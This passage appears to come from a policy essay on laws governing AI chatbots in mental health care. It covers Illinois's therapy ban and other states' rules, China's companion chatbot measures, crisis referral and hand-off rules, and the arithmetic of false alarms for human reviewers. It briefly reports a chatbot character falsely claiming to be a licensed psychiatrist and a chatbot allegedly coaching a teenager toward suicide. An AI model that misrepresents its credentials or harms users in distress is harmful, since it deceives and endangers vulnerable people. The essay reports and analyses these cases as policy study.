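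Whether the judge decided before reading the AI's draft is a sensible test, and easier to check than her state of mind. It is also demanding, because judges would lose most of the time savings AI could offer. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument from role-reversibility would support this stricter practice, because they hold that someone who could be in the defendant's place must do the judging. A judge who starts from a machine's draft may still be doing the judging, depending on how she uses the draft.

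### Being heard and being re-scored

Someone who asks for a human may want a different result, somebody to listen, or often both. Organisations can provide one without the other. Under Article 22, a person may express her point of view and obtain human intervention. An organisation could give her a 500-character text box, have an employee with full authority read her comments and recheck the score, and send back the same answer. That could be a lawful and even careful review, though she would not have talked to anybody.

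Evidence suggests that people value being heard for its own sake. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley, an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the target was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke afterwards, when their opinion could no longer change the target, thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did.

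The result supports giving people a hearing. But if people feel better after speaking to someone who can't help them, a company can improve its complaint statistics by hiring sympathetic staff with no power over accounts. The courier might feel better after talking to them but would still be suspended. Whoever hears a complaint needs to listen and be able to act on it. Of the rights described here, those in the Platform Work Directive come closest to requiring both. Its contact person must discuss the worker's circumstances and have the competence, training and authority for that role, although changing the decision may require a separate review.

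A chatbot could record the pupil's account of her autumn and pass it to a teacher with the power to set the mark aside. Article 22 would probably allow this, because it requires a human to intervene but doesn't require that human to record the account. This arrangement would be poor if she wanted to see that her teacher had understood.

These rights help much more with decision tasks than with care tasks. A counselling chatbot's cold reply is usually not a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, so Article 22 gives the user no right to contest it. The consumer-law rights concern financial products, so a customer can insist on a human when a chatbot sells him a pension. None of these laws entitles someone to a human reply when he tells a companion app that he can't face another evening alone.

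## Laws that reserve therapy for licensed professionals

Users of companion apps have no right to a human reply, but several American states bar companies from selling AI therapy. Several of these laws are modelled on the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 1 August 2025 and took effect the same day.

### The Illinois Act

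The Act bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health.

A separate rule limits what the professionals themselves, who include psychologists, social workers and counsellors, may delegate. They may not let AI:

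- make therapeutic decisions independently;
- interact with clients directly in any form of therapeutic communication;
- generate recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The Act defines therapeutic communication as any spoken, written or non-verbal interaction, in a clinical or professional setting, intended to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental, emotional or behavioural health concerns. Its examples include suggesting strategies, reflecting a client's thoughts, and "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological or emotional distress". Because the definition covers expressing empathy, it makes no difference whether AI can feel anything or how good its replies are.

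The Act allows only humans to converse with clients, but a therapist may have AI draft a treatment plan if she reviews and approves it. The law firm Orrick thinks she may also deliver a message drafted by AI if she judges it appropriate (*Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery*, 2025). That would make the Act less strict than it looks, since a therapist could routinely send clients expressions of sympathy written by AI.

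Professionals may use AI for two kinds of support work, as long as they take full responsibility for it. Administrative support covers scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. Supplementary support covers keeping records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress, and finding outside services to refer clients to. If a therapist uses AI for supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed, she must tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what purpose, and get the client's written consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later.

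After a hearing, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, with the amount depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't define a single violation, so it is unclear whether an app that held a thousand conversations would have committed one violation or a thousand.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction, and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional ends with a catch-all that excludes physicians. Read literally, the definition would stop many psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.

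### Notes, an AI therapist and a kind chatbot

Illinois law mostly allows a therapist to use AI to write up her notes. Notes count as supplementary support, though she needs the client's written consent if the software transcribes the session. But if the software writes "client seemed hopeless", it may have detected a mental state, which the law bans AI from doing. In *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, a researcher who blogs as levon003 expects this ban to rule out tools that infer a patient's state from a transcript. A cautious therapist would have the software record what the client said, and would write her own impressions of how he felt.

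An app sold as an AI therapist is clearly illegal in Illinois, even if it is honest about being AI and its users do well. Its maker's most obvious way around the law is to sell it as self-help. levon003 has "no idea what the line is between therapy and self-help", and expects some makers to avoid the law by relabelling their products. European medical device law has the same weakness.

The hardest case is a general chatbot that comforts someone. Suppose the bereaved pupil lives in Chicago and tells a chatbot from her bedroom that she can't do anything since her mother died, and it replies kindly and asks what her mother was like. The reply is "reassurance, or empathy" by any ordinary reading, but the definition that mentions empathy requires a clinical or professional setting, and she is at home. That definition also only affects what licensed professionals may do with AI, and none is involved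 in this conversation.

The rule that binds everybody could still apply if the company is providing a service "to improve" her mental health. The company would say it provides a general tool that she happened to use when she was sad. The regulator could answer that the company trained the chatbot to respond warmly to distress and knows how many people use it when they are distressed. None of the exemptions clearly helps the company. A chatbot has no lived experience of mental illness, and "self-help materials" describes a workbook better than a conversation.

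The company probably has the better argument, unless it promotes the chatbot for therapy. If its argument failed, the Act would forbid every general chatbot to console anyone in Illinois, and legislators who wanted that would probably have written it more clearly. But the result is odd, because a therapist may not let AI comfort her client between sessions, even through a chatbot she chose and can check, while the client may get the same comfort at home from a chatbot that nobody in the state has checked.

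Some products fall in between. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character named "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening". A company that hosts such a character looks much more like one that offers therapy, even if it doesn't advertise therapy.

### How other states differ

In *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, Ruder (2026) counted seven states with bans by 10 November 2026, but their rules are quite different, as the table shows. Utah is not among the seven because it permits such chatbots.

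| State | In force | Rule on AI and therapy | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | A mental health chatbot may operate if it identifies itself as AI | Disclosure |
| Nevada | July 2025 | No AI built to provide mental health care, and none doing a school counsellor's work | Reservation |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only a licensed professional may conduct therapy | Reservation, with review of treatment plans |
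| Vermont | June 2026 | Companies need a professional to provide the service; professionals may use AI if they review and approve the service | Reservation and review |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Nobody may present AI as a qualified mental health professional | Closest to disclosure |
| Maine | July 2026 | Only a licensed professional may provide therapy | Reservation |
| Colorado | August 2026 | A therapist's AI may talk to clients only while the therapist takes part | Closest to monitoring, with review of treatment plans |
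| Rhode Island | June 2026 or January 2027 | Largely copied from Illinois | Reservation |

Rhode Island has two dates because sources disagree on when its law takes effect. An app maker's survey, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), lists the law as in force since 22 June, while *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists 22 June as the date of enactment and 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect.

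Nevada's wording deals better with general chatbots. In the text Moen quotes, a provider may not offer AI "specifically programmed" to do work that would count as professional mental health care if a human did it, or imply that its AI is a therapist or doctor. A general assistant that comforts a pupil probably breaks neither rule, but a character named "Psychologist" probably breaks the second. The maximum penalty is $15,000. *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that school staff may not give AI a pupil's words and ask whether she is in crisis. The bereaved pupil's counsellor would have to judge that herself, even when she is unsure and has nobody to consult.

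Utah's law treats users more like customers who need accurate information. A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI before someone first uses it, when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. Companies may not sell users' health information or use what users type to target advertisements. A company that files a thorough safety policy with the state gains a defence if it is accused of practising therapy without a licence. Tennessee's single-sentence law covers how companies present their AI, and MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports a similar law in Idaho.

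The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* allows AI to offer a client reassurance or empathy as part of therapy only if the therapist, the client and the AI are all interacting in real time. Reading the transcript afterwards isn't enough. This rule suits care tasks well, because a therapist who is present can correct a bad reply before it does much damage. But it also removes most of the savings from using AI, since the therapist has to be there for the whole conversation. The bill doesn't ban AI from detecting emotions, as Illinois does. It does protect clients from losing their therapy if they refuse to let AI record their sessions.

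The Colorado bill requires a therapist's involvement when AI is used with the therapist's own clients, but for companies that sell directly to the public, it mainly limits what they may claim. They may not represent their AI as providing psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed therapist, and may not suggest that therapist confidentiality protects users' data. Wellness tools such as journaling and coaching apps are exempt if they don't diagnose or treat disorders and carry a clear statement that they are not a substitute for clinical care.

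The final text of California's SB 903 would have let AI make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions and assess how urgently someone needed therapy, if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result (GovBuddy, *SB 903*, 2026). Its definition of therapeutic communication left out reassurance and empathy. The bill passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). A 2025 California law, AB 489, still forbids companies from implying that AI output comes from a licensed health professional, according to the National Law Review.

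### Approving the product instead of the person

Medical device regulators could control quality in another way, by testing the chatbot itself. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. As in Europe, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended use, so the FDA may never review a general chatbot or a wellness app. When an FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had not authorised any.

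States differ on how much weight to give an FDA decision. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets a professional prescribe or recommend software that the FDA has authorised, cleared or approved. SB 903 would have gone further by letting an approved or cleared chatbot talk to patients without a professional approving its replies. Colorado also exempts some products the FDA has accepted, but only if they don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders, and treating a disorder is the most likely reason for a company to seek clearance.

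Illinois has no exception for approved devices, so selling a chatbot as a therapist would be illegal there even if it had outperformed therapists in ten large trials. Weizenbaum would not object, because his argument for reserving such work for humans never depended on results. But the state gave a different reason in IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), where the head of the department objected to programs whose responses "harm patients". If harm is the reason, the law should have a way to allow a product shown to be safe.

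The Illinois Act also has no exception for research, although Vermont and Colorado both provide one. A trial like Therabot's, in which a chatbot treated people directly, could be legally risky to run in Illinois if recruiting volunteers counts as offering therapy to the public. The Act may therefore make it harder to gather the evidence that would justify changing it.

### Enforcement under older laws

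The state actions that Lopopolo describes rest on laws that predate chatbots. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to AI characters, for practising medicine without a licence. An investigator posing as a patient had found a character called "Emilie" that claimed to be a psychiatrist in Pennsylvania, gave a licence number the state says is invalid, and offered to assess whether medication might help. The company had until 1 September to respond. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio over claims that they market themselves as mental health tools.

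These cases suggest that a state doesn't need a new law to act against a chatbot that lies about its credentials. Reserving therapy for licensed professionals mostly adds a clear ban on products that admit to being AI and still offer to treat depression, so the argument for it has to be about more than deception.

States also differ on who can enforce these laws. As Moen points out, the Illinois Act gives injured users no right to sue, though they may have claims under other laws. Vermont and Tennessee treat violations as consumer protection matters and let private parties sue. Private lawsuits could matter a good deal if a state's regulator has few investigators. Federal politics is another uncertainty. Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists* suggested that the Act might test the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of AI.

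### The case for a licence

Supporters of these laws argue that licensing protects clients. Therapists must qualify before they see clients, and they then owe those clients a duty of care and confidentiality. A client harmed by a therapist can complain to a board that can take away the therapist's licence. People who use an app may have none of these protections and not realise it. Gretchen Rydin, who sponsored the Colorado bill, told DHInsights that patients were mistaking chatbots for legitimate therapy.

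Confidentiality is a serious argument for reserving therapy for licensed professionals. The Illinois Act makes communications between a client and a licensed professional confidential, but someone who confides in a general chatbot mostly has to rely on the company's privacy policy. People also tend to tell chatbots things they would hide from a person, so they may have more to lose. But legislators can solve this problem directly. Utah, for example, allows the chatbots but bans the sale of users' health information.

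Responsibility is harder to replace. A company can pay damages, but nobody can strike a chatbot off a register, and a new version may behave differently from the one that caused the harm. A named therapist can also be questioned about what she decided and why. Under SB 903, a therapist would not have faced discipline if her employer required her to use an AI tool and a violation resulted solely from a feature she couldn't control. The employer would have been responsible for deploying the tool lawfully. Legislators elsewhere could copy this provision, because it shifts blame toward those with more control over the tool.

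The argument from qualifications is weaker. Illinois lets clergy and people who have been through addiction support others without a licence, so it doesn't regard unlicensed support as dangerous in general. One could defend these exemptions by arguing that a priest or a fellow sufferer offers a different kind of relationship. That defence is closer to Pugh's reason for valuing humans than to a concern about training.

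Supporters also have interests of their own. The Illinois regulator listed protecting the jobs of behavioural health providers among the benefits of the Act. *SB 903*, a California Legislature committee analysis, names psychologists' and family therapists' associations and a healthcare workers' union among the bill's sponsors, and the California Hospital Association and the telehealth company Teladoc among its opponents. Professionals may well be right about the dangers, since they see the patients, but they would benefit from a ban on a cheap competitor even if it turned out to be safe.

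### The argument from access to care

Critics reply that many people can't get the licensed therapist these laws require, and that banning AI therapists doesn't give them one. In August 2024 the US Health Resources and Services Administration estimated that 122 million Americans, more than a third of the population, lived in areas with too few mental health professionals. Others live near a therapist but can't afford one or can't take time off work for weekly sessions.

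The laws do allow therapists to use AI to be more productive. A therapist who uses software to cut note-taking from eight hours a week to four could see perhaps four more clients a week. That would be useful, but it would not close a gap of that size or help people who need support at three in the morning.

The more worrying objection is that the law may push people towards less safe products. According to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, people already use both general and specialised chatbots for cheap emotional support at any hour. If Illinois removes only the specialised ones, a depressed man may move from an app with crisis procedures and a clinical team to a chatbot with neither. The law would then have eliminated AI therapists but left him worse off. It would also have driven out the companies most willing to say that they treat illness, and so to accept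 a regulator's questions about it.

This objection assumes that specialised apps are safer, which is plausible but far from established. Staff monitored Therabot's messages during its trial, but a company that charges ten dollars a month for an app may not pay for that. Someone may also trust a product called a therapist enough to stop looking for treatment, which happens less often with a general chatbot. The objection is a strong argument against banning tested and monitored chatbots, but a weak one against banning untested chatbots marketed as therapists.

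Together, the arguments favour a law closer to Vermont's or to California's vetoed bill than to the Illinois Act. A state could prohibit companies from selling untested AI therapy, let a device regulator approve tested products, and require a professional to prescribe them or be on call. Anyone who accepts Weizenbaum's or Pugh's argument will think that this concedes the main point. But they would need to explain why the state should enforce that view on an adult who has no therapist.

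### Measuring whether the laws reduce harm

Because states adopted these laws at different times, researchers could compare changes in Illinois after August 2025 with changes over the same period in similar states without such a law. Utah would be a useful comparison because it regulates the same products without banning them.

Suicide rates alone would be a poor measure of these laws' effects. Illinois has roughly 1,500 suicides a year, and chance could easily move that number by 75 in either direction, so a single year's figures would not show whether a law had prevented thirty deaths. Emergency visits for self-harm are more common, so a smaller effect could be detected in them, but states have also been passing laws on companion chatbots, and it would be hard to separate the effects of the two kinds of law.

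Researchers would learn more by following the users of an app that withdraws from a state. They could ask these users, after a month and again after a year, whether they had found a therapist, moved to a general chatbot, talked to a friend or given up, and measure their symptoms each time. If most found a therapist, the critics' main objection would fail. If most moved to a general chatbot and got worse, the law would have done harm, even if every company obeyed it.

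Regulators could also record which kind of product was involved when someone is harmed. If nearly all serious cases involve general chatbots and companion characters, a law aimed at products sold as therapy targets the wrong products. Vermont has an early chance to ask for these figures because its AI Advisory Council must report to legislators by 15 January 2027 on how mental health professionals use AI, and recommend any changes to the law.

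## Rules for passing a user in distress to a human

Laws on companion chatbots mostly let people confide in a chatbot for as long as they like, but require the company to act when a user seems to be in danger. New York's law, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect in November 2025, and China has had national rules since 15 July 2026. Most of these laws don't require the company to bring in a human, and one of the deaths that influenced American lawmakers suggests why that matters.

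Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) says that a chatbot had "coached" him. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, the company's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody stepped in. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are accurate, neither the flags nor the chatbot's advice to seek help brought a human into the conversation.

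### Four steps, and how each can fail

A hand-off begins with detection, in which software looks for signs of danger in what the user writes. The company has to set a threshold for how strong those signs must be to trigger an action. The action might be showing a hotline number, alerting a parent or connecting the user to a counsellor. The last step is follow-up, when someone finds out whether the user got help.

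Distress is hardest to detect when people only hint at it. A man who asks his sister to take his dog may be planning a holiday or a suicide, and software that reads one message at a time can't detect that he has sounded worse every night for a month. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which companion users tend to have.

No threshold for passing a user to a human suits everyone, because a low one will make the chatbot interrupt people who are only sad and a high one will make it miss some who are in danger. Lv and colleagues found that most models tend to overestimate danger.

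A system can correctly detect that a user is in distress and still respond in a way that doesn't help. A hotline number is no use to someone who won't call it, and alerting a parent could make things worse for a child who is afraid of that parent.

Follow-up gets the least attention, although it may matter a good deal. In a 2018 study led by the psychologist Madelyn Gould, about 80% of surveyed American crisis line callers who had received follow-up calls said the calls had helped stop them from killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, so the true effect is probably smaller. None of the laws discussed below requires a chatbot company to check on a user the next day.

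### China drops the human operator

China's first draft contained the strictest hand-off rule of any of these laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the draft on 27 December 2025. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft required companies to have human operators take over the conversation if a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. The company also had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, and to report on its takeover arrangements when it assessed the safety of its service.

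The final measures, adopted on 10 April 2026, set two levels of response and don't mention a human takeover. They are translated in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. When a user has extreme mood swings, the chatbot must promptly respond with calming words and encourage him to seek help. When he has clearly shown that his life or health is in danger, or when he faces or has suffered a serious financial loss, the company must intervene, for example by offering suitable help, and promptly contact his guardian or emergency contact. Software could do all of this without an employee reading the conversation.

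The measures don't explain the change. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, argues that regulators removed requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale. This is Concordia's inference, but it is plausible because the final version also narrowed the rules to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and excluded study aids and work assistants that don't.

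Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, called the takeover "logistically complicated" and passed on a warning from the scholar Jeremy Daum that someone who believes a conversation is private may get worse if a stranger suddenly appears in it. Daum's point is good, but it seems to be more a reason to warn users beforehand, or to ask before bringing anyone in, than a reason to have no human. It also applies to the duty that survived, because a call from a frightened mother can be as much of a shock as a message from a counsellor, and she has probably had no training in what to say.

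The final measures rely more on families than the draft did. The draft required companies to collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details only from minors and elderly users, while the final version requires them to ask every user. A widower who talks to an app every evening may have nobody to name. Companies may also have some discretion over when to contact someone. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) read the duty as one to contact somebody "where necessary", although the measures contain no such qualification.

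董 and 汪 (2026), two law scholars at Xiamen University, identify a different gap in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*: the measures sort users only by age, and so give no special protection to an adult with a serious mental illness. They propose that companies assess users' vulnerability before switching on the most immersive features, and repeat the assessment when someone's behaviour changes sharply. They acknowledge that a person's mental state is sensitive information, that an old diagnosis may no longer be accurate, and that a questionnaire can be wrong. They would therefore let users challenge the result and have a human review it, and forbid companies to use it for pricing or profiling. That would be fairer than scoring users without telling them, but people would be asked to describe their illness to an app before they had any reason to trust it.

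#### What the platforms did

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine under the measures at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which applies to violations that harm someone's life or health. A large company would hardly notice this, so the regulators' power to order a service to stop probably matters more.

Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, shut down user-created personas around the day the rules took effect, before anyone ordered them to and with about ten days' notice, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). Some users had modelled their personas on relatives who had died, and they mourned them again. The companies were responding to the measures as a whole, and no one has shown that the crisis duties in particular caused the shutdowns, though withdrawing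 a companion does free a company from having to intervene when its users are in crisis.

People who lost a persona can still talk to the general assistant in the same app. It is unclear when the measures would apply to that assistant, because they cover only continuing emotional interaction and leave companies to judge much of what counts. Some users may instead move to smaller apps that kept their personas running. Either way, a user in despair could end up talking to a chatbot that has no emergency contact for them.

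### American states rely on referral

The American laws mostly require a chatbot to tell the user where to find help. The table compares four of them with the two Chinese versions.

| Rule | Trigger | Required action | Human at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, draft of December 2025 | User explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm | Take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Required |
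| China, in force July 2026 | Clear danger to life or health, or serious financial loss | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Not required |
| New York, in force November 2025 | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer to crisis services | Not required |
| California, in force January 2026 | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer to crisis services | Not required |
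| Oregon, in force January 2027 | Thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or intent | Refer to the 988 crisis line, and intervene further if the user goes on | Not specified |
| Washington, in force January 2027 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders | Refer to crisis services | Optional |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a hotline or crisis text line. The company must publish the protocol's details and use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address such thoughts, including a referral.

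A referral is a weak hand-off because the user has to complete it. Someone who confides in a chatbot may have chosen it because he couldn't face talking to a person, which is what a referral requires him to do. But a referral costs the company almost nothing and doesn't reduce the user's privacy. It can also inform people who didn't know they could text a crisis line.

Oregon's law covers the user who sees a crisis line number and keeps talking. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, explains that companies must use clinical expertise to decide what further intervention the chatbot provides, but that the law doesn't define the intervention. A company might have the chatbot ask again, more gently, or it might connect the user to a counsellor. Had such a rule applied to Adam Raine, whether he was connected to a counsellor would have depended on which intervention OpenAI chose. Washington's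 law allows "automated or human-mediated responses", so a company can choose the automated kind.

By the middle of 2026, about a dozen states had laws on companion chatbots. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that all of them require crisis referral, and that Connecticut and Rhode Island extend it to users who talk of harming others. A suicide hotline is poorly suited to those users, and the potential victim may need a warning more than the user needs a referral. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's governor signed a set of child-protection bills in September that include limits on chatbot sessions.

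#### Incentives to flag too much

The states also differ on who can enforce their rules. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, and the maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

Both laws penalise a company for failing to refer someone, but not for referring people who are fine. A cautious company will therefore show the hotline number to anyone who sounds low. But a user who has seen the same notice twenty times after complaining about his job will probably stop reading it, and may then miss it when he needs it.

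From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many referral notices they issued. The number will be hard to interpret, since a high count could come from a careful company, a crude detector or an unusually troubled group of users. The number of people who opened the link or contacted a crisis line would be more useful, but the law doesn't require companies to report it.

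### What companies do themselves

OpenAI goes further than these state laws require. In August 2025 it said that human reviewers looked at conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and that it might report imminent threats to the police. At that time it didn't refer cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy. A month later it changed its approach for teenagers. If a parent has linked their account to their teenager's and software detects a possible danger, a small trained team reviews the case and can alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification. According to Just Security in 2026, reviewers may also involve law enforcement in rare cases.

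In this arrangement, a human decides whether an alarm is real before a parent hears about it. However, it works only if a parent has linked the accounts. The bereaved pupil's father, who has lost his wife and has a household to run, may never have heard of the feature.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was considering letting adult users choose someone ChatGPT could contact in a severe case. A chosen contact is likely to be more help than a name typed into a compulsory form, because the user has thought about who would cope well with the call. This option has the same weakness as China's approach, since the loneliest users have the fewest people to choose from.

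Other companies have automated the referral or restricted who can have these conversations. Anthropic said in December 2025 that a detector in its Claude app shows a banner with crisis services when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Character.AI, which faced a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, though they can still turn to other chatbots.

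### Why most flags are wrong

Like the system for finding depressed pupils, a detector of suicidal users raises mostly false alarms, because so few users are in danger at any one time. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people a week.

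Suppose a companion service has 1,000,000 weekly users and the same proportion, 1,500 people, are at risk. Suppose also that its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, though real detectors may do better or worse. It then flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about 12% of its flags are right. Most flags are wrong because the 1% error rate applies to a group more than 600 times as large as the group at risk.

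The company could make the detector stricter. The second column below assumes a setting that catches only 60% of people at risk but wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others. The last row assumes a reviewer needs ten minutes per flag and has 30 hours a week for reviewing.

| Per 1,000,000 weekly users | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom it flags | 1,350 | 900 |
| People at risk whom it misses | 150 | 600 |
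| People it flags wrongly | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 47% |
| Reviewers needed | 63 | 11 |

The strict setting saves 52 salaries and spares about 9,000 people a false alarm each week, but it misses 450 more people in danger. Whether that is worth it can't be calculated, because it depends on what happens to people after they are flagged.

If the only action is to show a hotline number, the sensitive setting is clearly better. A wrong flag irritates the user for a few seconds, and many wrongly flagged users are probably unhappy enough to find the number useful. If the action is to call the user's family, the sensitive setting would needlessly alarm nearly 10,000 families a week and tell them something the user had meant to keep private. It would therefore make sense to set a low threshold for referral and a higher one for human review, and to contact families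 or the police only after that review. China's measures also call for a gentle response to strong emotion and a stronger one to clear danger, but they leave out the human review in between.

The sums also show how much staff the Chinese draft would have required. A service as large as ChatGPT was in late 2025 would need about 50,000 reviewers at the sensitive setting and more than 8,000 at the strict one just to read the conversations, and taking over a conversation takes much longer. For a small app, the difficulty is staffing every hour of the week. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours takes six people working 30 hours each. Neither burden is obviously unreasonable for a company that profits from people's loneliness, but a small company might well close rather than comply.

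OpenAI's 0.15% figure is a limited guide to how many people need help because it covers only those who said something explicit that the company's software could recognise. It leaves out people who hide what they intend, and text-based detectors will catch few of them.

#### Who will still confide

Suppose the bereaved pupil types "I can't do anything since Mum died" and the chatbot's detector flags it. She is grieving but not in danger. If the rule is to send alerts automatically, her father gets a message that evening saying she may be at risk. He might be glad of it, and it might start a conversation they both needed. Or he might panic and take away her phone, and she would learn to keep such feelings to herself.

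It isn't known how many users would react like that. But most of the young Americans who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody about it. Many of them presumably value the privacy, and some would stop confiding, or switch to an app without alerts, if they knew that a parent might hear. If enough of them did, a hand-off rule would stop the detector from finding the people it is meant to help. A company should still tell users about its alerts in advance, because those who discover them by accident will feel betrayed and warn their friends. It could also have the chatbot ask users before it contacts anyone, unless a life seems to be in immediate danger.

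A company could test whether the way it explains its alerts discourages users from mentioning suicide. It could randomly assign users to different explanations and compare how often each group mentions suicide over the following months. If one group mentioned it far less often, that would be worrying, because the explanation is more likely to have led users to hide suicidal thoughts than to have reduced them.

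### The people who answer

Reviewers would spend their working day reading about other people's distress, and at the sensitive setting about seven in eight flags would be false alarms. Boredom and dread make it hard to stay alert. A reviewer who has dismissed thirty flags in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly, and if that user dies, the reviewer is likely to blame herself, whatever her employer does.

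Supporting people in distress may harm the workers who do it. A 2018 review by the psychologist Taneile Kitchingman and colleagues found signs of stress, burnout and vicarious trauma among telephone crisis workers, and some indication that workers in distress respond less well to callers. They found only seven studies good enough to include, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Content moderators, who check posts on social media, have reported similar harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims from moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement doesn't prove that the work was the cause, though few companies pay that much to settle a complaint they consider baseless.

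If distress makes responders worse at their job, their workload affects users' safety as well as their own welfare. None of the laws in the table limits how many conversations one person may review or sets training requirements for reviewers. The Chinese measures come closest, since they require companies to employ content-management staff suited to the type and size of the service, but those staff could be people who remove illegal posts. A reviewer who judges whether a user is at immediate risk of suicide needs to know how suicidal people talk and to have a clinician to consult when unsure.

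A reviewer also has less information than a crisis counsellor, because she usually can't ask the user anything. The 988 line says it involves emergency services in fewer than 2% of its contacts. Its counsellors can settle most cases without them because they can ask a caller what he means and whether he is safe, and agree with him on what he will do next. A reviewer with a transcript has to guess whether the danger is real, and if she wrongly guesses that it is, the police may go to the home of a man who was quoting a song.

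If a user agrees, it would be better to connect them directly to a crisis counsellor from inside the chat, with a short summary so that they don't have to start again. With a referral, the user has to contact the service themselves. Direct connection would also shift work to the crisis lines. If one in ten of the people flagged at the sensitive setting accepted, the lines would receive more than 1,100 extra conversations a week for every million users. California's law requires companies to direct users to these services but doesn't require them to help pay for the people who answer.

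## Whether human overseers improve decisions about people

People who review distress alerts have to find a few real emergencies among thousands of false alarms. Overseers who check marks, risk scores and rankings have much the same problem, because most of what they see is acceptable and they have to correct the errors without spoiling the rest. An overseer who corrects many errors can still make the decisions worse overall if she also spoils enough of the acceptable ones.

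### When overruling a machine reduces errors

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. An overseer's sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and her response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she sees. If two teachers are equally good at recognising a wrong mark, but one acts on a hunch while the other waits until she is nearly certain, the first will correct more wrong marks but also change more right ones.

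A simple sum shows when this does more good than harm. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, H the share of those wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and F the share of right outputs that she wrongly overturns. She reduces the number of errors only if

H × e > F × (1 − e)

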